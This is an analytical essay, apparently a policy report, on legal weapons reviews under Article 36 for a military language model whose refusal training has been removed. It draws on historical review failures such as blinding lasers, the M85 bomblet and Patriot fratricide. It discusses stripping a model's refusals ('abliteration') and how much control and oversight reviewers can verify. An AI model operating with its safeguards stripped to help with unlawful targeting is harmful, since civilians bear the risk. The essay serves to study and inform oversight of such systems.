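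Calling it a database is a version of the office-software argument. Buchan looks instead at what forces do with the output. On this approach, a surveillance system needs a review if it collects and processes information for use in targeting. Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy? are therefore means of warfare, even though people make the final decisions, while software for mapping terrain or navigating a ship is not. The boundary is less clear in practice, since planners also look at terrain maps when they choose targets. Article 36 also covers equipment with no autonomy, so a decision-support system can need a review even though the ICRC does not count it as an autonomous weapon if a person makes the decision.

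The headquarters model clearly meets this test when it proposes targets, and it also does when it summarises intelligence, if officers use the summaries to choose targets. An identical copy in the ministry's pensions department would be office software, so a single ruling on "the model" can't cover every place where the ministry installs it.

In their Lieber Institute article, Goussac and Liivoja put less weight on the labels, warning that an overly legalistic reading of Article 36 can make reviews less useful. They point to a functional approach set out by Damian Copeland, another specialist in weapons reviews. The reviewer works out what a system does, whether international law regulates any of those functions, and whether forces can comply with the law when they use it. The rules that protect civilians from attack apply to proposing targets, and the right to privacy may apply to summarising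 intercepted messages. Few rules apply to operating the message system unless a message is an order to fire.

This wider coverage is useful because armed forces now concentrate their use of AI on the stages before force is applied, such as planning and targeting, according to Geairon (2026), in *Deciding under algorithms*. Reviewers who looked only at munitions would miss most of that use. But a functional review needs a list of functions, and a general-purpose model doesn't come with one. The ministry has to write the list, and a shorter list makes the review quicker.

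Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, the other possible basis for a duty to review, could apply even if a model falls outside the definitions. A state that fields a model that proposes targets without checking that its forces can use it lawfully has arguably failed to ensure respect for IHL. CCDCOE's *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*, a reference page from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, says it is widely held that this duty requires legal reviews. McKee and Colclough, writing in a personal capacity, likewise infer a responsibility to assess new "technologies" as well as weapons. But Article 1 prescribes no procedure, so the United States could reply that its commanders' legal advisers are enough.

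Buchan's reading of Article 36 is the most convincing of these. The word "means" would add little to "weapon" if it covered only things that injure, and a system that nominates people for bombing affects a force's offensive capability more directly than most equipment does. States that have joined the Protocol should therefore review the headquarters model. The United States' own definitions probably would not require a weapons review of it.

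### The reviewer's file

If the ministry does submit the model, the reviewer needs a file of facts about it. The US Navy uses a plain-language memorandum, according to a 2017 description by the U.S. Department of Defense. It lists the weapon's parts and explains how the weapon works, how many people it takes to operate, whether it is portable, and exactly how forces will use it. It also covers how the weapon's accuracy compares with that of similar weapons, what it does to people and objects, and what the tests found. Lawand's list covers the effects in more detail, with entries for the size of the wounds, the likely death rate, whether an ordinary hospital could treat the injured, and how long any environmental damage would last.

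Many of these entries would be blank for the headquarters model. The useful ones would be its planned use and its accuracy, though accuracy would be useful only if the testers had measured how often the model's proposed targets were genuine military objectives. Neither list covers how the model handles an unlawful request or whether it stops on command. The closest item on Lawand's list is whether forces can control a weapon's effects in time and space, which mainly concerns dangers such as munitions that still threaten civilians after a battle.

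Reviewers can still ask for more information. Lawand thinks they should have the power to demand it and to order tests, and the US Army's senior lawyer is allowed to request it from the developer. A reviewer who knew what to ask for could therefore obtain results on refusals and shutdown without any change in the rules, but otherwise the file could be complete without them. The tests may also not exist. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they are testing it.

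### The legal questions in order

The reviewer first looks for a rule about the particular kind of weapon, then applies the general rules for all weapons. American reviewers ask three main questions, about unnecessary suffering, indiscriminate effects and specific bans. If the weapon passes, they check for legal restrictions on its use. The table follows Lawand's longer list.

| Question | Typical concern | Answer for the headquarters model |
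|---|---|---|
| Does a specific rule ban or restrict it? | Poison gas, blinding lasers | No specific weapons ban covers it |
| Would it cause unnecessary suffering? | Bullets that expand in the body | It wounds nobody itself |
| Is it indiscriminate by nature? | A weapon that forces cannot aim at a military target | Probably not, but its error rate matters |
| Would it cause widespread, long-term and severe environmental damage? | Large-scale destruction of nature | Not directly |
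| Does other international law restrict its use? | Mass surveillance | Possibly, if it processes civilians' data |

The ministry can correctly answer the questions about specific bans, suffering and the environment, but it will learn almost nothing from the answers. A user could ask the model how to make nerve gas, but the treaties ban the gas, not software that can answer questions about it. The model might propose a strike on a fuel depot beside a river, but the damage would depend on the attack a commander then ordered.

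The question about indiscriminate effects is more promising, because a model that regularly mistook civilians for fighters would be dangerous to rely on, but the legal threshold is high. The U.S. Department of Defense treats a weapon as inherently indiscriminate if using it would necessarily break the rules on distinguishing civilians from military targets or on proportionality. A model that is wrong one time in ten doesn't meet this test, since the officer can reject its bad proposals. The general rules also set no maximum error rate, so a reviewer who knows how often the model is wrong may have no legal limit to compare that with.

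Reviewers get more useful answers from the rules that commanders apply case by case. Commanders must distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, and take feasible precautions to reduce that harm. Buchan argues that reviewers should ask whether a system makes these rules harder to follow. Buchan thinks Where's Daddy? does, because striking low-level fighters at home creates a clear risk of excessive harm to the people around them. Buchan would have the reviewer require a careful assessment of civilian harm before each attack and tell commanders to consider waiting or using a smaller munition. For the headquarters model, the same question would lead the reviewer to check whether officers can tell its good proposals from its bad ones in the time they have.

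Whether a review considers other international law depends on the country. If the model summarises the intercepted messages of a whole city, Buchan would expect the reviewer to consider the right to privacy, including the unsettled question of whether that right protects people outside the state's territory. The US Department of Defense says that its reviews generally do not consider human rights law. Reviewers in one country could therefore restrict the model's use for surveillance while those in another do not.

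Lawand adds the Martens clause for cases that no rule covers. The clause keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Some lawyers treat it as a separate test that every weapon must pass. Buchan accepts that such a test would strongly constrain weapons that select human targets on their own, so it is closer than the other questions to a test of human control. But Buchan regards the clause only as an aid to interpreting other rules, and the United States denies that it has independent legal effect.

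### Normal or expected use

Reviewers apply all these questions to a weapon's "normal or expected use". Lawand takes this standard from the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, which says that a state need not analyse "all possible misuses" because people can misuse almost any weapon.

The standard works well for an artillery shell. A shell has a known range, fuse and blast radius, and gunners fire it at things they want to destroy. Engineers can learn most of what the reviewer needs to know by firing it on a test range. A gunner could fire it at a school, but that is true of every shell and is no reason to reject a particular one.

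A general-purpose model has no comparable normal use. Staff at the headquarters will ask it to do things that nobody had in mind when the ministry bought it. Goussac and Liivoja point out that a reviewer has to foresee a system's effects in the normal circumstances of its use, and here the ministry can't list those circumstances. The ministry can avoid the problem on paper by describing the use narrowly, say as "summarising reports for intelligence staff". But if the targeting staff then start using the model, the review will remain correct only for the original use, which will no longer be the main one.

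Developers train models to refuse largely to prevent misuse, so a reviewer who sets misuse aside also sets aside many of the situations in which a missing refusal would matter. Under the standard, a state need not consider every possible misuse, but it can still consider the likely ones. If a ministry gives a model to thousands of people and its own trials show that some of them ask for help with unlawful acts, the ministry can expect those requests once the model is in use.

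### What the reviewer can decide

Most weapons are lawful in some circumstances and unlawful in others, so approval often comes with conditions. Australia's 2024 guide, which Buchan quotes, lets reviewers find a weapon "generally lawful, but with the following employment considerations". Buchan imagines an autonomous vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately in rough conditions. The reviewer can approve it and give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which they may use it.

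For the headquarters model, a reviewer might require officers to read the underlying intelligence before they approve a target, or forbid connecting the model to a weapon. Lawand says such restrictions belong in the rules of engagement or operating procedures. The reviewer can also ask for changes to the system itself, which could include restoring some refusals if forces could not otherwise use it lawfully.

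How much these conditions achieve depends on the reviewer's authority. Lawand argues that buying a weapon without a favourable finding is hard to justify. In the United States, the reviewing lawyer gives an opinion on whether the purchase is lawful but generally cannot impose conditions on use unilaterally. The lawyer can recommend training or rules of engagement, but other officials write them, often for a whole class of weapons. Writing them for a whole class would suit language models badly, because two models in the same class can differ greatly in their accuracy, their refusals and the software they can operate.

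### Whether removing refusals changes the answers

Removing refusals does not by itself change the answers to most questions in a legal review; almost none of them depend on it. The weapons treaties don't ban software that answers every question, and IHL places the duty to refuse unlawful orders on people, not on their tools. On Buchan's reading, a model that proposes targets is a means of warfare whether or not it declines other requests.

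Removing refusals can still affect a review indirectly. A model that won't discuss strikes is of little use for targeting, so removing its refusals may make it a means of warfare. The removal may also make earlier test results unreliable. If the headquarters model's supplier used abliteration, which lowered EdgeRunner 20B's scores on military tasks, the ministry could not rely on trials of the original model to estimate how often the edited version proposes the wrong target.

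The missing refusals also matter when a reviewer asks, as Buchan recommends, whether the system makes the law harder to follow. Suppose a tired planner asks for every building the enemy might be using, and the list includes a working hospital. A model with refusal training might object, though not reliably. Losing that possible objection gives the reviewer a stronger reason to require a second officer to check each list against a register of protected sites.

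A critic of removing refusals could go further and argue that the duty to take feasible precautions forbids a state from removing a safeguard that protects civilians. This argument is weak for today's refusals because they are unreliable, but it would be much stronger if a ministry removed a reliable warning about hospitals.

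## How much states disclose about their reviews

Article 36 requires a state to review its weapons, but it doesn't require the state to publish the review or tell anyone that it took place. If the ministry submitted its headquarters model to the lawyers, people outside the government would learn of this only if the ministry chose to announce it or a national public records law forced it to.

### How many states review their weapons

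Article 36 binds more than 170 states, but researchers know of far fewer that have a standing procedure for following it. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) put the number at "fewer than 20" in an undated release. That figure probably dates from around 2017, when *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) described the number as very limited. There doesn't appear to be a newer count.

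Even if all of those states had joined the Protocol, they would make up fewer than one in eight of its parties. Joining also does not reliably show whether a state reviews its weapons. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of talks in Geneva, Ukraine's delegate says, without naming any states, that some parties have no review procedure while some states outside the Protocol have effective ones.

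The count may be too low, because a state can review weapons without a standing procedure. Switzerland had no systematic reviews before 2007, and Germany used a different format until it set up a permanent group in 2015. A state could also keep its procedure secret. But a procedure on paper doesn't show that officials use it. An outsider needs at least the number of reviews to judge whether they do.

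Few figures on the number of weapons reviews are available. Nine states described their procedures to SIPRI for its 2017 compendium: the United States, New Zealand, Britain, Sweden, Norway, Germany, Switzerland, Belgium and the Netherlands. Sweden reported about two or three reviews a year. The Netherlands reported that it had approved very few weapons without conditions, but did not say how many it had reviewed. There seems to be no public register of completed or published reviews, so nobody can give a reliable world total for either.

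### What a state could disclose

A state could disclose some parts of a review and keep others secret. The table shows what an outsider could learn about the headquarters model from each kind of disclosure.

| Disclosure | What an outsider would learn | Main reason to withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| That a review took place | Officials decided that the model needed one | The model's existence may be secret |
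| How reviewers did it | Which rules they applied and what kinds of test they required | Weak, since several states already describe their methods |
| The result | Whether they approved the model, and on what conditions | Conditions can reveal weaknesses, and legal advice is confidential |
| The test evidence | How often the model proposes wrong targets or helps with unlawful requests | It can reveal weaknesses and trade secrets |

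Goussac and Liivoja put most weight on openness about review methods. Military AI has no international verification system like those for nuclear and chemical weapons, so national reviews are a state's main way to show others that it can use its systems lawfully. They suggest that states explain how they review a system, at what points in its life, and against which standards. They accept that a state may have good reasons to keep the results and technical details to itself.

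The existence of a review procedure is better evidence that a missile was reviewed than that a language model was. A missile is clearly a weapon, so if a state has a procedure for reviewing weapons, an outsider can reasonably assume that the missile went through it. Lawyers disagree about whether a language model used at headquarters is a weapon or a means of warfare, and an official may settle the question before any reviewer sees the model. In Belgium, the head of the defence ministry's legal department passes a request to the review commission unless he or she concludes that the item falls outside the definitions. An outsider who knew the whole Belgian procedure might still not know whether a particular model had reached the commission.

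### Openness in four countries

Sweden appears to be the most open of the nine states in the compendium. An independent body conducts its reviews and must report on its activities to the government every year. The public can ask to see the body's record of decisions and any unclassified documents. A Swedish citizen could therefore ask whether the body had reviewed a language model and might be allowed to read the decision, although test reports on a model for a classified network would probably be classified too.

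Even the yearly number of reviews is useful. If the Swedish forces announced six purchases of targeting software in a year and the reviewers reported two reviews, a journalist would know to ask about the other four purchases.

The United States publishes detailed rules for its reviews but classifies the reviews themselves. The Department of Defense told SIPRI that it documents every review, but that the records contain companies' proprietary data as well as classified information. Its lawyers often share reviews with colleagues elsewhere in the department. A country that buys an American system can receive some information from the review, so it may learn more than the American public. The department also has no single review office that could easily publish a yearly total of reviews. The public learned from a contract document obtained by The Intercept that the Pentagon had sought "minimal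 refusal rates".

Britain has described its review method but not who may read the results. Military lawyers at a defence ministry centre write formal legal advice, the experts they consulted confirm its facts, and another lawyer then checks it. Britain's entry in the compendium mentions no way for outsiders to see the advice. Belgium says it doesn't classify its reviews but shows them only to people who need to know.

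Australia has also concentrated on method. Its 2024 guide includes standard wording for conditional approvals, and in March 2025 its government held an expert meeting in Geneva, after two in Sydney. Officials from several countries explained how they review autonomous and AI-enabled systems, and *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises their presentations. This material is more useful to a government setting up its own procedure than to an Australian who wants to know whether lawyers have reviewed a particular chatbot.

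### Whether the reasons for secrecy hold for an unrefusing model

The most serious reason for secrecy is that an enemy could learn from a review where a system is weak. Suppose tests found that the headquarters model often proposed the wrong building when a report mixed old and new street names. An enemy who knew this could plant such reports. Some conditions of use would reveal just as much. If officers had to stop relying on the model whenever it produced more than fifty proposals an hour, an enemy would know to flood the area with decoys.

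The model's low refusal rate is a much less valuable secret. An intruder on the network would discover it within a few questions, and an enemy without access could do little with the knowledge, although it might make the network a more tempting target. Secrecy also protects less if the supplier started from a model with published weights, because the enemy can download the original, remove its refusals in a similar way, and take its time looking for weaknesses.

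States also commonly withhold information about their reviews to protect commercial secrets. The Netherlands restricts access to its reviews partly to protect manufacturers' information. At the Geneva talks, Türkiye stated for the record that the group's report should not be read as requiring states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data, according to another United Nations transcript. This is a good reason to protect a model's weights, training data and filter design, but not its refusal rate, which anyone with access to the model can measure. FitzGerald and colleagues published rates for 31 public models after putting questions to them. A supplier may worry that advertising a model that answers everything would hurt its reputation, but that doesn't make the refusal rate a trade secret.

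Commercial secrecy does more harm when it keeps information from the reviewers. Goussac and Liivoja point out that developers hold much of the evidence and expertise that a good review needs, and that trade secrets can limit what the state sees. If a supplier doesn't hand over test results, the ministry's lawyers can't consider them and the ministry can't publish them.

States can also invoke legal privilege, which keeps a lawyer's advice to a client confidential so that the lawyer can be frank. British reviews are formal legal advice and American ones are lawyers' opinions, so both states could make this argument. A lawyer who suspected that some staff would use an unrefusing model to get round the rules might leave that out of a document meant for publication. This is a good reason to withhold the lawyer's reasoning, but not the decision that follows. In the Netherlands, a commission advises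 and the defence minister then decides. The minister could announce that the forces may use a model to summarise intelligence but not to propose targets, without publishing the advice. The announcement would need to include at least the main conditions, because nearly every Dutch approval has conditions and readers would learn very little from the word "approved" alone.

### Proposals for exchanging information

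Most proposals for more openness would have governments voluntarily exchange information with each other, mostly about their review methods. This can be useful in practice. Dutch reviewers may give weight to a foreign government's assessment of a weapon if that government is willing to back it up, although Lawand's guide for the ICRC says each state must reach its own conclusion. Allies that buy the same model could at least compare test results if they have the same version with the same refusals removed.

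Some of these exchanges now cover software like the headquarters model. In April 2026 the ICRC brought legal advisers, military practitioners and technical experts together in Kyiv to discuss reviews of weapons that many separate groups develop and modify. The discussion included AI decision-support tools, according to *Legal Review of Weapons in the Context of Decentralized Development* (2026), a notice from HLS PILAC, a Harvard Law School research programme.

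The broadest recent proposal came from the 2026 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, held in A Coruña, Spain. Ermert (2026) reports in *Struggle for Rules for AI Use in War* that only 35 of the 80 states represented signed its recommendations. Germany signed, but the United States and China did not. The recommendations call on armed forces to assess a system's risks before deploying it and to document their decision-making, so that investigators can later establish who was responsible. They apply to military AI generally and so would cover the headquarters model, but a ministry could keep all the required records without publishing any. Ermert also mentions hopes for a shared database of incidents involving military AI. Other governments could learn about failures from it, but not whether anyone had reviewed the system beforehand.

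The UN talks on autonomous weapons have dealt with legal reviews more directly. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. A group of governmental experts (GGE) has been drafting possible rules on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Its draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), encourages "the voluntary exchange of relevant practices" on legal reviews, subject to national security and commercial restrictions.

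The draft listed reviews among the things states should do "in addition to their legal obligations". Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected that many states are already legally obliged to conduct reviews, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) also wanted the phrase deleted. Britain's delegate, according to the United Nations transcript, considered the sentence on exchange particularly valuable because it could build international confidence in the standards that states apply. Türkiye, which hasn't joined the Protocol, agreed to the group's report on the understanding that each state would conduct reviews according to its own obligations. The group adopted the report by consensus on 4 September, according to a later United Nations (2026) transcript.

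The treaty's parties then held a review conference, which ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it. The conference gave the expert group until the end of 2028 to work out an instrument and postponed deciding whether it will be binding.

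Even a binding instrument might not cover the headquarters model. The talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, whereas an officer approves each target this model proposes. But the group's chair stated for the record that its working description of such weapons depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. One could therefore argue that the description covers a model that could fire a weapon after a single change of permissions, though a government that regards the model as office software would be unlikely to agree.

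### What an outsider could find out

An outsider trying to find out whether lawyers have reviewed a particular model without refusal training would currently get furthest in Sweden, where they could request the decision. In the United States, they could infer from the regulations that the model probably didn't need a weapons review, but to learn more they would depend on leaks, lawsuits or disclosures by the supplier. Britain and Australia have published material explaining how their reviewers work. In most of the other countries bound by Article 36, an outsider would struggle to establish that a review procedure exists.

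The smallest useful improvement would be a short public notice for each model. It would give the date, the office responsible, the model's version and general purpose, and whether that version's refusals had been reduced. It would also record whether the lawyers reviewed the model or decided that it didn't need a review. Otherwise, outsiders couldn't tell whether the lawyers had ruled out a review or had never been sent the model. The version matters because a supplier could remove the refusals after the lawyers had finished. The notice would contain no test results, source code or legal reasoning, so the usual grounds for secrecy would hardly apply.

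The notice alone would be only the ministry's word, so a security-cleared body outside the ministry, such as a parliamentary committee or a state auditor, would need the right to demand the file and confirm that it exists and concerns the version named. If the model's existence is secret, the ministry could send the notice to the committee instead of publishing it.

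## Where weapons reviews have failed

Strictly speaking, a legal review fails only if the lawyers misjudge the law, rely on bad evidence, or do the work too late or not at all. But people also tend to blame the review when a weapon later causes foreseeable harm.

| What went wrong | Main case | Legal review on record |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers approved something that states soon banned | Lasers used against people, 1988 | A general US opinion, published in full |
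| Experts gave different answers about the same object | Raufoss bullet, 1998 onwards | US reviews from 1998 and 2000 |
| Trials gave a misleading failure rate | M85 bomblet, 2003 and 2006 | None known |
| A weapon attacked its own side | Patriot missile, 2003 | None known |

Engineers, trainers or buyers, rather than lawyers, may be at fault in the M85 and Patriot cases, but both cases are still useful for judging what a review could miss.

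### Lasers that states banned seven years later

On 29 September 1988 the US Army's senior lawyer signed an opinion that forces could lawfully use lasers to blind enemy soldiers. The ICRC's *United States, Memorandum of Law* (1988) reproduces the text. Hays Parks, head of the Army lawyers' international law team, prepared the opinion, and Navy and Air Force lawyers agreed. It answered the question in advance for any laser the services might later develop, without reviewing a particular weapon.

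The law forbids weapons "calculated to cause unnecessary suffering", but states have never agreed on what that means. Parks therefore compared lasers with other causes of injury in battle. Shell fragments, bullets and mines had blinded American soldiers in both world wars, Korea and Vietnam, and they often killed as well, so he considered laser injuries more humane. He also noted that soldiers riding on a tank could lawfully be blinded when a gunner aimed a laser rangefinder at it, and he saw no sense in the law protecting a soldier walking ten metres from it. Sweden and a few other states had proposed restrictions for years without success, and Parks took this as an acknowledgement that lasers were lawful.

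That last argument is weak, because a government can oppose a ban simply because it wants the weapon. The comparison with deadlier weapons would also allow almost any weapon that seldom kills.

By May 1995 Human Rights Watch (1995) had identified ten American laser programmes. One was the Laser Countermeasure System, a rifle-mounted device that the Army described as a weapon against optical sights. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* reports that a 1994 Army legal review, released under the Freedom of Information Act, showed that the device could burn out retinas from up to 3,000 feet away. According to Human Rights Watch, the Pentagon decided in June 1995 to go ahead with it. In September the Pentagon announced a new policy on blinding lasers, but Human Rights Watch thought the policy had been worded to let existing programmes continue.

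In October 1995 a conference in Vienna adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently. The ban does not cover blindness caused incidentally by other military lasers, so states accepted the inconsistency that Parks had objected to. The rifle-mounted laser never became a standard weapon. An Army project manager quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Optical warfare* blamed this on the "public stigma" of laser weapons, not on a legal finding.

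The 1988 opinion may have been right about the law at the time, since it took a new treaty to ban these weapons. But it treated the failed proposals as settling the legal question, when the Army could have read them as a sign that its lasers might soon be illegal. Some countries ask their reviewers to look ahead. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, Norway considers rules that it expects to be bound by soon, and New Zealand considers likely developments in the law of war. Belgium does not try to anticipate changes.

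States are still negotiating over military AI, so the reviewer of the headquarters model should name the uses that new rules might restrict, such as attacking targets without an officer's approval, and confirm that the ministry could block them later. The ministry can't expect a model without refusal training to decline newly banned requests, so it would need a filter, an enforced limit on what the model can operate, or a supplier obliged to train the model to refuse them.

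### A bullet that experts judged differently

The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 forbids explosive projectiles that weigh less than 400 grams. The Raufoss multipurpose bullet, developed in Norway, weighs about 43 grams and contains explosive. Its designers intended it to pierce the skin of a helicopter or light armoured vehicle and burst inside.

In December 1998 the ICRC told American officials that its tests showed the bullet violated the declaration. Much of the public record of this dispute comes from a 2006 article by Parks, who carried out the American reviews of the bullet and led the US delegation that defended it. His account is partisan, but it shows that the two sides disagreed about both the law and the facts.

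Parks reports that the ICRC considered the bullet illegal if there was any chance of it exploding inside a human body. Experts from the four manufacturing countries (Norway, Belgium, Switzerland and the United States) thought it would be illegal only if its makers had designed it to explode on hitting a person. Their test would therefore allow a bullet that occasionally exploded in a soldier by accident.

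The ICRC had fired the bullet at full speed from 100 metres into blocks of glycerine soap. Parks objected that soldiers mainly use the bullet against equipment 500 to 1,500 metres away. He also argued that soap exaggerates the damage because it keeps the shape of the widest cavity, whereas flesh springs back. The experts demanded a new test, held in Thun, Switzerland, in September 1999, which focused mainly on slower shots that imitated a range of 500 metres.

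The new test didn't settle the matter. The official Swiss report suggested that the explosive might have started burning late in six of eighteen shots, and early in two shots fired at full speed. In 2001 the ICRC said that half the bullets fired in the two tests had exploded. A Norwegian defence research director concluded in 2004 that the smudges in the soap came from a small incendiary charge in the bullet's nose, and that the main explosive had not gone off. Both tests also used bullets made in 1989 and 1994, before the main explosive changed to a less sensitive one in 1997.

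Norway told a treaty meeting in December 2001 that the bullet fully complied with international law, and Parks writes that no government disagreed. Australian and Belgian reviewers also considered it lawful. But Finabel (2026), which works on cooperation between European land forces, still says that multipurpose bullets of this calibre violate the declaration at first sight, even though they have become commonplace.

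Parks's objection about range is weaker than it looks. He accepts that neither law nor doctrine stops soldiers from aiming the bullet at people, and an enemy may be much closer than 500 metres. His point about the explosive is stronger, but it applies only to newer bullets, and armies could still have had older ones in stock.

A model without refusal training could easily cause the same kind of argument. Suppose testers ask it to plan an attack on a clinic, and it describes the best approach route but adds that the attack may be illegal. The supplier could count this reply as a warning, while a critic could count it as help with a crime. Before testing, reviewers should decide which replies count as failures, how many they will accept, and exactly which version they are testing, so that neither side can choose a definition to suit the results.

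### Reviews that came late

The Raufoss bullet may also be an example of a late review. A US Navy board approved its explosive safety in March 1985, but the only American legal reviews that Parks mentions date from 1998 and 2000. Unless there was an earlier one, the lawyers reached their first conclusion thirteen years after the safety engineers, even though American policy already required a legal review before purchase. Norway, where the bullet came from, had no review committee until 1994, though its officials may have checked the bullet in some other way.

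By 1998, an American reviewer would have found it awkward to reject a bullet his own government had approved years earlier. Parks also had to defend it abroad between his two reviews. He had been on the American delegation to United Nations weapons conferences since 1978, according to the Air Force JAG Corps' *W. Hays Parks and the Law of War*. None of this shows he was wrong about the bullet, but a lawyer with fewer commitments would have found it easier to reject it.

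Reviews that never took place are harder to document, partly because states keep much about their reviews secret. Methods of warfare seem especially likely to escape formal review. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the Dutch commission, which dates from 1978, had reviewed only one method of warfare by 2017. Dutch lawyers advise on military doctrine and commanders' decisions through other channels, so this doesn't prove neglect, but it adds to the worry that lawyers may never hear of a new use for an existing model.

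There is even less time to review a language model than a bullet. Under Hegseth's 30-day target for fielding new models, a headquarters could come to depend on one within weeks. The lawyers should finish before staff get access, while the ministry can still reject the model or have it changed. Belgium lets legal advisers make a quicker assessment when its commission can't meet in time. A ministry could do the same for a model it needs urgently, provided the full review follows by a fixed date and access ends if it doesn't.

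### A bomblet that did better in trials than in war

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters small bombs, called bomblets, over a wide area. Those that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. The Israeli M85 bomblet has a self-destruct device meant to set it off if the main fuse doesn't. Manufacturers reported failure rates of around 1%, which persuaded Norway and many other countries to buy it, according to Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organisation that clears unexploded bombs.

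British forces fired 102,802 of these bomblets in Iraq in 2003. Their commanders assumed that 0.74% would fail to explode, leaving about 760 on the ground. A bomb-disposal expert who worked there remembered finding two to four unexploded ones in the area covered by each shell, which would mean 4,000 to 8,000 in total. That was only an impression. Better evidence came from Lebanon, where Israel used the M85 in 2006. For *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) surveyed places where the bomblets had landed and calculated failure rates of 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2% at the three sites with enough data.

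These three sites may not be typical. People reported them because they had found unexploded bomblets there. Norwegian People's Aid, which published the study, also wanted a ban. But the researchers left out shells that had failed to open properly, and including them would have raised the failure rates. The M85 did better than the older American bomblets used in Lebanon, and Ynetnews reported that Israel later began switching to it. Buyers had good reason to prefer it to the older types, but not to expect a failure rate of 1%.

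In 2006 Norway tested 9,408 bomblets and 104 failed, a rate of 1.11%. According to the study, the trials were misleading because the bomblets landed on hard, flat gravel, where the main fuse nearly always works. The backup self-destruct device could have worked in only 35 cases, and it failed in 9 of them. King and colleagues consider 35 cases too few to establish how reliable the device was. On soft or overgrown ground, more main fuses would have failed and many more bomblets would have depended on the backup.

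Manufacturers and governments could also choose a measure that made a weapon look safer. Norwegian People's Aid gives the example of a trial in which 350 of 5,000 bomblets fail but only 35 of those are armed. The failure rate is 7%, but a "dangerous dud rate" that counts only armed bomblets is 0.7%. The 315 unarmed duds can still kill someone who handles them.

Norway had told other governments in 2004 that it would accept a failure rate of no more than 1%, whatever the terrain. According to Human Rights Watch, it suspended the use of cluster munitions in May 2006 while it tested them, and in November it extended the suspension until states agreed on a treaty. More than 90 states joined the negotiations, and in 2008 they adopted a convention that bans most cluster munitions, including the M85.

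Norway and Britain both had review procedures by 2003, but neither seems to have published a legal review of the M85, so outsiders can't tell whether lawyers relied on the trial figures. Lawyers in some countries might not have considered such figures. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that Dutch reviews usually leave out reliability because the purchasing process already covers it. Germany normally gives its reviewers a statement of how reliable a weapon is and what risks remain when forces use it as intended. The German practice is better, though a statement based on trials over gravel would still have misled the reviewer.

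The case of the self-destruct device closely parallels that of an unrefusing model. Refusal training makes a model decline many dangerous requests before they reach any other safeguard. After a year without incidents, a ministry could conclude that its filters, access limits and monitoring work well, when they have had little to stop. Once the refusals are gone, all those requests reach the other safeguards. The ministry should therefore test each remaining safeguard separately on the unrefusing version, with enough dangerous requests to measure how often it fails.

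### Patriot and the allied aircraft

Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks flying objects, classifies them and fires missiles at those it identifies as threats. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003 it shot down a British Tornado, which its software had classified as a missile that homes in on radar, and a US Navy F/A-18, which it had classified as a ballistic missile. Three aircrew died. Two of the eleven targets that American Patriot units fired on in that campaign were friendly aircraft.

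The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was protecting, and none of them did any damage. Its engagements therefore made it look very good at stopping missiles but very dangerous to friendly pilots.

The board found several causes. The electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it already had in many exercises, and Patriot batteries had weak links to other radars. Patriot also operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained its crews to trust the software. That might suit a heavy missile attack, but coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 missions during the campaign, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Even if errors were very rare, Patriot was likely to hit a friendly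 aircraft eventually. The board recommended giving operators more control.

Engineers knew about part of the problem. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, reports that earlier trials had shown the software misclassifying targets. The developers didn't fully correct this, and operators' training didn't cover it. The Army assumed that crews would catch the errors but never tested whether they could. In the Tornado's case, the Patriot crew had less than ten seconds to decide. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted in a briefing that twelve years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened some of the skills operators needed to keep track of aircraft.

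No legal review of Patriot appears to be public. The Army fielded the system in the early 1980s, when American policy already required weapons reviews, so there should have been one. The Lieber Institute's *Hays Parks on the Means and Methods of Warfare* gives examples of published American reviews. They cover lasers, rifles, shotguns and ammunition, where the main legal question is often what the weapon does to the human body.

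Even a careful legal review could have approved Patriot. The rule on distinguishing civilians from military targets does not protect a state's own pilots, and shooting at ballistic missiles is lawful. The US Department of Defense told Boulanin and Verbruggen that targeting issues don't generally determine whether a weapon itself is lawful. But software that misidentifies a fighter as a missile might also misidentify an airliner, so a reviewer would have had a legal reason to ask about such errors. Hawley mentions a warning from 1988, when the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner.

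The shootings were accidents, but they also come close to a loss of control. Patriot fired on aircraft its operators did not want to attack, and the crews had only seconds to notice the mistake and stop it. Having a person in the firing process did not guarantee that anyone would correct the software. The same worry applies to the analysts who check Lavender's suggestions. When the Army tested new software and procedures in 2006, three years after the shootings, Hawley's team still saw simulated attacks on friendly aircraft far too often, along with many of the same training problems.

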